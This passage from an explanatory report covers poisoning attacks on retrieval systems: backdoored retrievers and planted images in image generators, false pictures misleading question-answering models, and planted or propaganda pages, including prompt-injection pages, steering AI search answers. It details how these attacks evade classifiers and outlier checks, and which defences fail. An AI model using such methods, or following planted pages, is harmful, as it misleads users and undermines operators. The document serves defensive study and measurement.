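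Ordinary prompts gave slightly better pictures than before, because the researchers had also trained the retriever to match ordinary captions with their pictures. An operator who tested the download on ordinary prompts would have had no reason to suspect it.

### Nothing for an image classifier to flag

Most of the planted pictures would pass any safety filter. The ten target descriptions included a rooster on the grass, a house on a lake and a street in the rain. Only one, a gun on a table, might trigger a safety classifier. The class targets included a pelican, a tent and a backpack, and the attacker's pictures of them were ordinary ImageNet photographs already in the database.

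The harm comes from matching a picture with the wrong prompt. A photograph of a rubbish dump is harmless in a database, but it could damage a hotel's business if it shaped the output whenever someone asked for a picture of that hotel. A classifier that checks each picture by itself cannot detect this mismatch.

Removing the planted pictures would not stop the attack either. When Fang and colleagues used the altered retriever with a clean database, the attack still succeeded on 81.2% of free-text prompts, compared with 96.4% with the planted pictures. The altered retriever steers a prompt containing the trigger towards a kind of picture, such as tigers or roosters, and a database of 20 million image crops already contains many of these.

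The trigger may also influence the generator by a second route. As Fang and colleagues describe the system, the retriever converts the prompt into a vector that the generator receives along with the neighbours. If the trigger shifts that vector towards the target, the vector itself steers the generator towards the attacker's picture, and no change to the database can prevent this. However, the attack does not need this second route, since it worked almost as well, at 95.5%, on a version of the generator that receives only the neighbours.

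A content filter could still limit the damage. If the operator had removed every violent picture, the altered retriever would have none to fetch, although the generator might produce violent images from what it learned in training. Fang and colleagues expect a vision-language model to be good at finding harmful pictures in a database, but they did not test one.

The supplier can make such a filter useless by releasing only the pictures' vectors, which are all this generator needs, because the operator then has no pictures to inspect. To check whether the planted vectors would stand out, Fang and colleagues ranked all the vectors by their distance from their neighbours, with the most isolated first. Across the six versions they tried, no planted vector ranked higher than about 12,000th, and most were below the millionth place.

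Fang and colleagues argue that the attack would fail if the user used the planted pictures with an uncompromised retriever, because nothing would connect the trigger to the pictures. They give no figures for this case, but the argument is convincing for their attack. Replacing the retriever should therefore protect the user far better than cleaning the database.

### Attempts to repair the retriever

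Fang and colleagues tested five defences on free-text prompts.

| Defence | What it does | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.4% |
| Further training | Trains the retriever on clean captioned pictures | 81.0% |
| CleanCLIP | Retrains the retriever with a method designed to remove backdoors | 90.3% |
| Unlearning | Tries to erase the backdoor from the retriever | 90.2% |
| TextPerturb | Makes small changes to the wording of every prompt | 96.3% |
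| UFID | Generates pictures from variations of a prompt and rejects the prompt if they look suspicious | 40.5% |

UFID worked best, but the attack still succeeded two times in five. UFID also has to generate extra pictures to check a prompt, which would take a lot of computation for a busy service. Fang and colleagues give no false positive rate for it. TextPerturb hardly affected the attack and made ordinary pictures worse, raising the FID from 21.6 to 26.3.

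The researchers also looked for unusual patterns in the vectors the retriever produced for prompts. Two standard methods caught 16% and 21% of the triggered prompts when set to wrongly flag 5% of ordinary ones.

Altered retrievers cause similar problems in text systems. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) found that an altered retriever lowered the quality of a search agent's answers by 19 to 31 points out of 100, even though the documents were clean. Further training on clean data did not remove the fault.

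### Planting pictures without altering the retriever

An attacker who can't alter the retriever may still be able to add pictures to the database. *Red-teaming Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models via Poisoning Knowledge Bases*, a paper for the computer vision conference CVPR 2026, introduces such an attack, called JOB. The attacker has no access to the system's internals. They add a few pictures of the target, then use an automated search to find a natural-sounding phrase that, when added to other prompts, makes the retriever fetch those pictures.

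The researchers planted four pictures per target in a database of 50,000 and compared JOB with their own version of BadRDM. The ranges cover two versions of Blattmann and colleagues' generator.

| Attack | Success in retrieval | Success in generation | Accuracy on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 62–66% |
| JOB | 74–78% | 53–57% | 60–63% |
| BadRDM | 70% | 38–40% | 53–55% |

BadRDM did much worse here than in Fang and colleagues' tests. The database and targets were different, and researchers may not tune a rival method as carefully as their own. Results for ordinary prompts also got worse, so a quality check might sometimes reveal an altered retriever.

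Both attacks succeeded more often in retrieval than in generation. The paper attributes this weakness in earlier attacks to conflicts between the retrieved pictures and the user's prompt. For example, a prompt for a fire engine can partly counteract retrieved pictures of a tiger.

JOB's success may be partly due to the wording of the added phrase. In the paper's examples, the phrase loosely describes the target, so the words alone might lead the generator towards it. Comparing results for the same phrases with and without the planted pictures would separate the two effects.

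A safety classifier has little to flag here either, since the targets include bananas, pizza and koalas. Deleting the planted pictures should help more than it does against BadRDM, because the retriever has no hidden link to the target, but the operator would still have to find them. JOB's test database was 400 times smaller than the one in Fang and colleagues' free-text test, so its success rates may not hold for a large collection.

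### Planted pictures and written answers

Planted pictures can also mislead models that consult images to answer questions in text. Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *MM-PoisonRAG*, planted one false picture with a matching caption for each question. An attacker without access to any of the models got the wrong answer they wanted for up to 46.4% of questions, and one who knew the retriever's weights did so for up to 56.8%. These figures come from a set of 125 questions, with the model reading one picture per question. On a larger set, where the model read two pictures per question, the attacks succeeded on at most 23% of questions, probably because a genuine picture often appeared next to the false one.

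An attacker with full access to the retriever and the language models could do much more damage. A single planted picture, designed to look relevant to every question, reduced accuracy on the larger set to below 1%.

Ha and colleagues tested two ways to find planted pictures, each set to flag 5% of clean ones. Checking whether each picture matched its caption found none of the planted pictures. Checking for odd captions and signs of image manipulation found 3% to 10% of them, at best twice as many as flagging 5% of pictures at random would have found.

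In *Vis-Poison*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted false evidence in the picture alone. They took a genuine photograph relevant to a question and had an image editor change the detail that answers it. If the question is how many toes a rooster has, for example, an attacker can alter only the foot. An automatic caption will probably mention only a rooster, so checking the caption would reveal nothing false.

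The researchers tested 1,260 questions with databases of 30,000 pictures and six recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The attack succeeded for 40% to 65% of the questions, depending on the models and the retrieval method. These rates exclude the roughly one in four photographs that the editor failed to alter convincingly. Even when a model had answered correctly without a picture, an edited picture led it to give the attacker's answer 62% of the time on average.

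A forgery detector blocked 3.9% of a sample of 180 edited pictures, and a check of the captions for malicious instructions and false claims blocked 22.8%. When the edited picture ranked first, giving the models three pictures instead of one lowered the attack's success rate only from 70.6% to 63.1%.

### What an operator can check

The most useful precaution against BadRDM is to get the retriever from its original publisher. Fang and colleagues' argument supports this precaution, but nobody has measured how well it works. An operator can compare the downloaded file with the publisher's official version, and any difference shows that someone has changed it. A difference does not prove an attack, because suppliers also have honest reasons to adapt a retriever to their own pictures.

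Fang and colleagues altered only CLIP's text encoder. This suggests that an operator could restore the original encoder without recalculating the image vectors. Other attackers might alter the image encoder too, and the operator would then need the images themselves to calculate new vectors. This is a good reason to refuse a database that contains only vectors.

An operator who wants to keep an adapted retriever could check its choices with a second, independent retriever. Fang and colleagues doubt that a clean CLIP model can reveal the backdoor if the operator does not know the trigger or the target pictures. This is a serious problem for tests run in advance, but checks on every live prompt would include the trigger whenever a user typed it.

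The second model could score how well the fetched pictures match the prompt. Four pictures of tigers fetched for a prompt about a frying egg would score very low. Pictures fetched for an unusual prompt would also score low when the database has no suitable ones, which would cause false alarms. Nobody has tested this check against BadRDM.

Checking with a second retriever would probably work less well when the attacker has planted pictures for an uncompromised retriever to find, because both retrievers can pick the same planted picture. Ha and colleagues designed pictures to fool CLIP and found that many also fooled two other retrievers, OpenCLIP and SigLIP. Liang and colleagues' edited photographs also ranked first with several retrievers. A second retriever might catch more of the pictures that Ha and colleagues designed to match every question, because those were less effective against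 other retrievers.

The operator could also have a vision-language model check whether the finished picture matches the prompt. *ImageRAG* already uses a similar check to decide whether to retrieve pictures. The check would catch a tiger generated in place of an egg without anyone having to judge whether the picture is harmful. This is an untested inference, however, and the check would miss an attack that changed only a small detail.

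Finally, the operator can log which pictures the retriever fetched for each output, and the retriever's version. In Fang and colleagues' test, the same four pictures made up nearly 90% of what the retriever fetched for triggered prompts. A log would therefore probably show the same pictures fetched for many unrelated prompts, though this is again an inference. The pattern would be harder to see if the supplier had planted nothing and relied on the altered retriever alone, because the fetched pictures would vary more.

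A log is most useful after a user reports a strange picture. The operator can use it to find other prompts that fetched the same pictures or produced similar output, and look for a phrase they share. Blocking that phrase would be a temporary fix, since the retriever might contain other triggers. BadRDM worked with as many as 16 triggers in one retriever.

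## AI search over the open web

An AI search company cannot delete someone else's web page the way an operator can delete a planted picture from its own database. Anyone can publish a page, and a system that searches the web may start using it within a day. The company can only choose which pages to leave out. The search engine's ranking filters out some pages, a developer can exclude particular sites, and the language model can disregard a page it has read.

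Unreliable pages turn up even without an attack. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, examined 8,933 top-ranked results for typical user questions. They found that 380 of them (4.3%) came from content farms or similar sites. (Zhan and colleagues' training method has the same name but is unrelated.) If such pages appeared evenly across searches, a model that read five results each time would come across at least one in

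1 − 0.957⁵ ≈ 20%

of searches. The researchers also asked a search agent 1,000 health questions with and without web search. Searching changed its yes-or-no answer to 46 of them, often in favour of risky or unproven treatments.

### Joke answers in Google's AI Overviews

In May 2024, Google launched AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, for all its US users. People soon shared summaries that recommended eating rocks or using glue to keep cheese on a pizza. According to *AI Overviews*, Google's blog post about the errors, practically nobody had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread, and few serious pages dealt with the question, a gap Google calls a data void. The summary faithfully repeated one of the only pages on the subject, a satirical article that a maker of geology software had republished on its website. The advice about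 glue came from a discussion forum.

A list of unreliable sites would probably have missed the article about rocks, since a geology company's website looks like a good source on geology. Google instead announced more than a dozen changes, including these:

- It limited satire and humour in AI Overviews.
- It limited user-generated content, such as forum posts, in answers where it could give misleading advice.
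- It improved its detection of nonsensical questions, which should not get an AI Overview.
- It restricted AI Overviews for kinds of question where they had proved less helpful, and refined its rules for health.

The limits on satire and forum posts filter the sources. When a question is restricted, the user sees ordinary links instead of a summary, so no filter is needed. Google gave no figures on how much either kind of limit reduced errors. It reported policy violations for fewer than one in 7 million distinct queries with an AI Overview, but that figure covers harmful, obscene or otherwise forbidden content and leaves out summaries that are only inaccurate.

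A strict limit on user-generated content would also remove a lot of material. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) cites a finding that such content makes up about 30% of the citations in AI search engines' answers to political questions.

### The Pravda network in chatbot answers

Some publishers want AI systems to repeat false claims. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. It published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites had about 955 visitors a month. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded that the network was probably aimed at AI models instead of human readers.

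NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested whether chatbots would repeat false claims that the network had spread (*A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, 2025). Its analysts wrote three prompts about each of 15 claims. One prompt asked neutrally about the claim, one assumed that it was true, and one imitated a person trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers from ten chatbots, 34% repeated the false claim, 48% debunked it and 18% gave no real answer.

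The 34% measures how often chatbots repeated the claims, not the network's influence. Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to a Pravda article that contained a false claim, so at least 95 of the roughly 151 false answers had no such link, although two of the ten chatbots never cite sources. The network mostly copies its material from elsewhere, so a chatbot could have found the same claim on another site.

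A few weeks later, in April 2025, the academic study *LLMs grooming or data voids?* found a much lower rate. Researchers gave four chatbots 13 prompts, repeating each prompt four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the false claim. A test by NewsGuard and the US broadcaster NPR in July 2026 found a rate between the two.

| | NewsGuard, March 2025 | Academic test, April 2025 | NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 |
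|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Different prompts | 45 | 13 | 30 |
| Prompts meant to produce misinformation | A third | None of its own, but five adapted from NewsGuard | None |
| What counted against a chatbot | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | Confirming the claim | Anything short of a clear debunking |
| Share of answers | 34% | 5% | About 25% |

The academic researchers criticised NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and not publishing all of them. NewsGuard replies in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that it has given researchers prompts and newer false claims on request. The scoring probably also explains part of the gap, because NewsGuard counted an answer as false if it repeated a claim and only urged caution. The academic test's 416 answers come from only 13 prompts, so a different choice of prompts could have changed the result considerably.

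In the academic researchers' study, all 34 chatbot answers that linked to the Pravda network came from narrow prompts, either NewsGuard's or others that closely matched Pravda stories. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced no such links. The researchers concluded that chatbots cite these sites because nothing better exists on the subject, and found little evidence that the network had manipulated the models.

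Both explanations can be true. A publisher who invents a detailed story creates a subject that no reliable source has covered, so the publisher's pages are the only ones about it. The researchers acknowledge that people can create data voids on purpose. The distinction still matters for filtering, because deleting the Pravda pages from the results would leave the chatbot with no good page to replace them, and it would have to say that it found nothing reliable.

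Chatbots became less willing to decline questions about the news. In NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, the ten chatbots repeated false claims about the news in response to 35% of prompts, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, as The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* reported. In 2024 they had therefore repeated false claims for about 26% of the prompts they did answer (18 out of 69). By this measure, roughly half of the increase came from answering more prompts, and the rest from repeating false claims more often when they answered.

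### Chatbots, summaries and plain links

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) tested chatbots on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, using a neutral question and a leading question about each. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Unlike the 2025 tests, this one included ordinary search results for comparison. A search failed if every relevant link on the first page repeated the false story uncritically, and an AI answer failed if it did not challenge the story at all.

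The search links failed to debunk a story more often than the chatbots did, but less often than the AI summaries on search pages. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of those they covered. The chatbots and summaries cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines linked to them, so the chatbots' advantage seems to come from how they used the pages rather than from a cleaner selection. However, one chatbot, Anthropic's Claude, cited such sites more often in answers that failed to debunk a story.

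Google said in 2024 that it aimed not to show AI Overviews for hard news. In NPR's test, they appeared for 27 of the 30 questions, so either Google has relaxed that limit or its system does not treat questions like these as hard news. Google disputes NPR's method, arguing that such questions are rare and that many of the failed answers contained useful context and links. Microsoft's search engine no longer generates summaries for the failed questions NPR reported to the company, but this fix does not cover new false stories.

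### A planted page about hot dogs

One person can fill a data void in an afternoon. In early 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website, "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", in which he invented a contest in South Dakota and ranked himself first. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he said that Google and ChatGPT were repeating his ranking as fact within 24 hours. The interviewer then searched for another subject Germain had made up, traffic police who use hula hoops, and Google's AI Overview described them.

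Germain had almost no competition in his hot-dog test. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that search interest in the topic was flat. In laboratory tests of poisoned databases, by contrast, planted passages usually had to outrank genuine ones on the same question. The hot-dog test therefore shows how easy it is to plant an answer where none exists, but gives little evidence of how easy it is to change a well-documented one.

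The false answer was hard to replace. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published a rival article that ranked her first, but the AI system she tested still named Germain. He suspects that his BBC article helped him, because it repeated the ranking while explaining that it was false. A search system that counts the pages that mention a claim can count a correction as support.

Pages can also reinforce each other's false claims by accident. In Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026), the search consultant Lily Ray describes asking Perplexity, an AI search engine, for news about her field. The answer included a Google update called "Perspectives" that never happened, and cited AI-generated articles on two agency blogs. Other sites copied the story, and ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews later repeated it. Checking a claim against several pages won't reveal that it is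 false if they all copied it from the same source.

Companies have strong motives to influence AI search, and many publish lists of the best products in their field with their own first. Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT drew on such a list in about 44% of cases when asked to name the best of something. The wider practice of writing pages so that AI systems will cite them is called generative engine optimisation. *GEOHunter* (November 2026) maps a network of such pages on the live web. Political sites benefit as well. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) summarises a September Politico article that found chatbots were passing on partisan talking points as neutral news.

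Google has responded by changing its rules and its ranking. Its spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers (Southern, 2026, *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*). Google also told search specialists that it had released more spam updates in 2026 because there was so much new content, and that it uses AI to find more of the spam (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Spam Updates Use AI To Find AI Spam*). By Ray's count, AI Overviews then cited self-ranking lists 38% less often. Of the AI answers that used such lists, 83% did not mention the company that wrote them (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*). A drop in citations may therefore overstate the drop in misleading recommendations.

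Older tricks for fooling search engines may already be much less effective. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) cites research in which the search stage removed pages that used those tricks, but text written to influence the language model still worked. A ranking system built to stop older search spam can therefore let through text aimed at the model.

### One unreliable page among six

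These incidents show that AI search can fail, but not how often a bad page misleads a model that has read it. Dong and colleagues designed SafeSearch to measure this. It has 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: hidden advertising, bias, harmful advice, misinformation, and prompt injection, in which a page contains instructions to the model. Every user question is harmless, so the test does not cover how searching can make models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

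For each question, the researchers took five real search results and added one page that a language model had written for the test. They always put this page last, and when an agent searched several times, they added it only to the first set of results. An attack counted as successful if the final answer had the specific bad effect the page was meant to cause. An automatic judge decided this and agreed with human reviewers in more than 95% of cases.

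Failure rates varied widely across the 17 models. GPT-4.1-mini failed in 90.5% of cases when it had to answer from a single search. The rate fell to 77.8% when it could choose to search up to three times, and to 57.4% in a deep-research system that split up the question and reviewed its findings. When models could choose their own searches, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the safest, failing in 4.6% of cases. Misinformation was the most effective kind of attack overall, probably because models cannot easily check claims about events after their training.

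A larger search allowance helped only when agents used it. The researchers compared agents that could stop searching at any time with agents that had to use their whole allowance. The table gives the attack success rate for GPT-4.1-mini.

| Agent | 3 searches | 6 searches | 9 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses its own searches, may stop early | 75% | 74% | 74% |
| Chooses its own searches, must use all | 50% | 44% | 37% |
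| Deep research, may stop early | 63% | 58% | 57% |
| Deep research, must use all | 59% | 56% | 46% |

The benefit may be smaller on the real web. The bad page appeared in only one search, so every further search brought in more legitimate pages. A network with thousands of articles could put a false page in the results of every search.

Dong and colleagues also tested two defences. Warning the model that some websites might be unreliable did little. Having GPT-4.1-mini check each page before the agent read it cut successful attacks by about half. The filter caught 44.2% of the bad pages, mostly because those pages made little effort to look genuine, so better-written pages would probably get past it more often. When answering a question, the same model often relied on a page that it could identify as bad if asked to judge it, which is a good reason to make the check a separate step.

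These percentages don't estimate how often AI search misleads people, because the researchers kept only test cases that had already fooled a small model, and every test included a bad page. People might not notice misleading answers, though. For agents that chose their own searches, an automatic judge rated the answers' helpfulness at 92 out of 100 with the bad page and 91 without it.

### The controls that developers can set

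A company that builds a product on someone else's model can restrict which sites the model searches. A blocklist names sites the search must leave out, and an allowlist names the only sites it may use. Anthropic's documentation for its web search tool describes both. An entry for a site covers its subdomains, so blocking example.com would block news.example.com too.

OpenAI's current web search tool supports filters, but an older version that some developers still use does not. LangChain, a company that makes software for building AI applications, states in its reference page *Interface WebSearchOptions* that an allowlist can hold up to 100 sites. Google's guide to image search does not describe a site list.

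An organization that needs tighter control, such as a hospital or a bank, can search a curated index instead of the whole web. Microsoft's search tool can run on Bing Custom Search, which lets a customer choose which sites to search. The customer then has to keep the selection up to date. Otherwise, a hospital could give its staff medical advice that has been withdrawn since it approved the pages.

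| Control | Who sets it | Evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on satire, forum posts and kinds of question | Google | No figures in its announcement |
| Spam rules for AI answers | Google | 38% fewer citations of self-ranking lists, by one consultant's count |
| OpenAI's site filters | The developer | One developer's test of whether blocked sites disappear |
| Anthropic's site lists | The developer | No known test |
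| Bing Custom Search | The developer or customer | No known test |

In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a developer reported that blocked sites still appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 test cases, or about 6%. OpenAI may have fixed the fault since, and the test did not check whether the blocked pages affected the answers. Still, developers who rely on a blocklist should compare it with the returned sources.

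Nobody seems to have run the more important experiment, which is to ask the same questions with and without a list and count the false answers. The questions could easily come from the tests by NewsGuard and NPR.

### Blocklists and allowlists

A blocklist can't block a site that nobody has listed yet. No list would have contained Germain's personal website before his experiment. NewsGuard warns that the Pravda network keeps adding domains, and that the same claims also appear on the sites it copies from. Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly in March 2025, according to The Decoder, but then began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform.

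False claims can also reach a model through sites that few operators would block. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the Pravda network in Wikipedia. An allowlist would have the same weakness, since most would include Wikipedia. Dong and colleagues describe a developer who exposed his private key and lost about $2,500 by using code that ChatGPT had taken from a fraudulent GitHub page. Any allowlist for programmers would include GitHub, since it is the main site for sharing code.

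An allowlist blocks the unknown website with an invented contest, and it keeps working when a hostile network registers new domains, but it also limits which questions the search can answer. A hundred sites may be enough for questions about drug doses, if they include the regulators and the main medical references. They would be little use for a question about a restaurant, a local election or an unusual software error. An operator could use an allowlist for medical questions and search openly for the rest, but would need a reliable way to tell which questions are medical.

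A model can also give a bad answer by misreading a good source, and an allowlist cannot correct that. NPR cites a study by researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, who found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* found that licensing deals with news publishers did not guarantee accurate citations, and that the tools sometimes cited copied versions of articles.

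Someone also has to decide which sites are reliable. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) excluded sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from the training data for a language model for European languages, and a search operator could use the same list. This works for a few notorious sites, but no court or government has ruled on most partisan news sites, and many readers would not want one to. A company like NewsGuard can rate them, though it then has an interest in showing that unrated sources are dangerous.

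Official approval would be a poor test in countries without a free press. NPR reports on a *Nature* study in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers attribute this to the government's control of the media. An allowlist of officially recognised Chinese news outlets would make the slant worse.

### What open search can find

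The case for open search is also strong, especially where reliable information is scarce. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert interviewed by NPR, has seen a chatbot find a conspiracy theory's only existing debunking, which was in Turkish. An allowlist of well-known English-language news sites would have excluded it and might have left the chatbot with only the conspiracy theory's own account. Google also defends forums as a source of first-hand information, even after its AI search results suggested putting glue on pizza.

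Unreliable pages can be useful evidence. When NPR's testers asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and related accounts, and that nobody had publicly audited them. It could trace the numbers only because it could find those sources. If a filter had removed them, the chatbot could still have said it found no reliable figure, but it could not have explained where the numbers came from.

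This suggests labelling doubtful sites in some cases instead of removing them. The search tool could give the model a page with a note that a government controls the publisher, much as Class-RAG stores unsafe examples with a label. Dong and colleagues' general warning had little effect, but a note about a particular page gives the model more specific information to use. In the academic test, only one of the 30 answers that cited a Pravda site without using it to support a false claim explicitly identified the site as a source of disinformation, which suggests that models need such notes.
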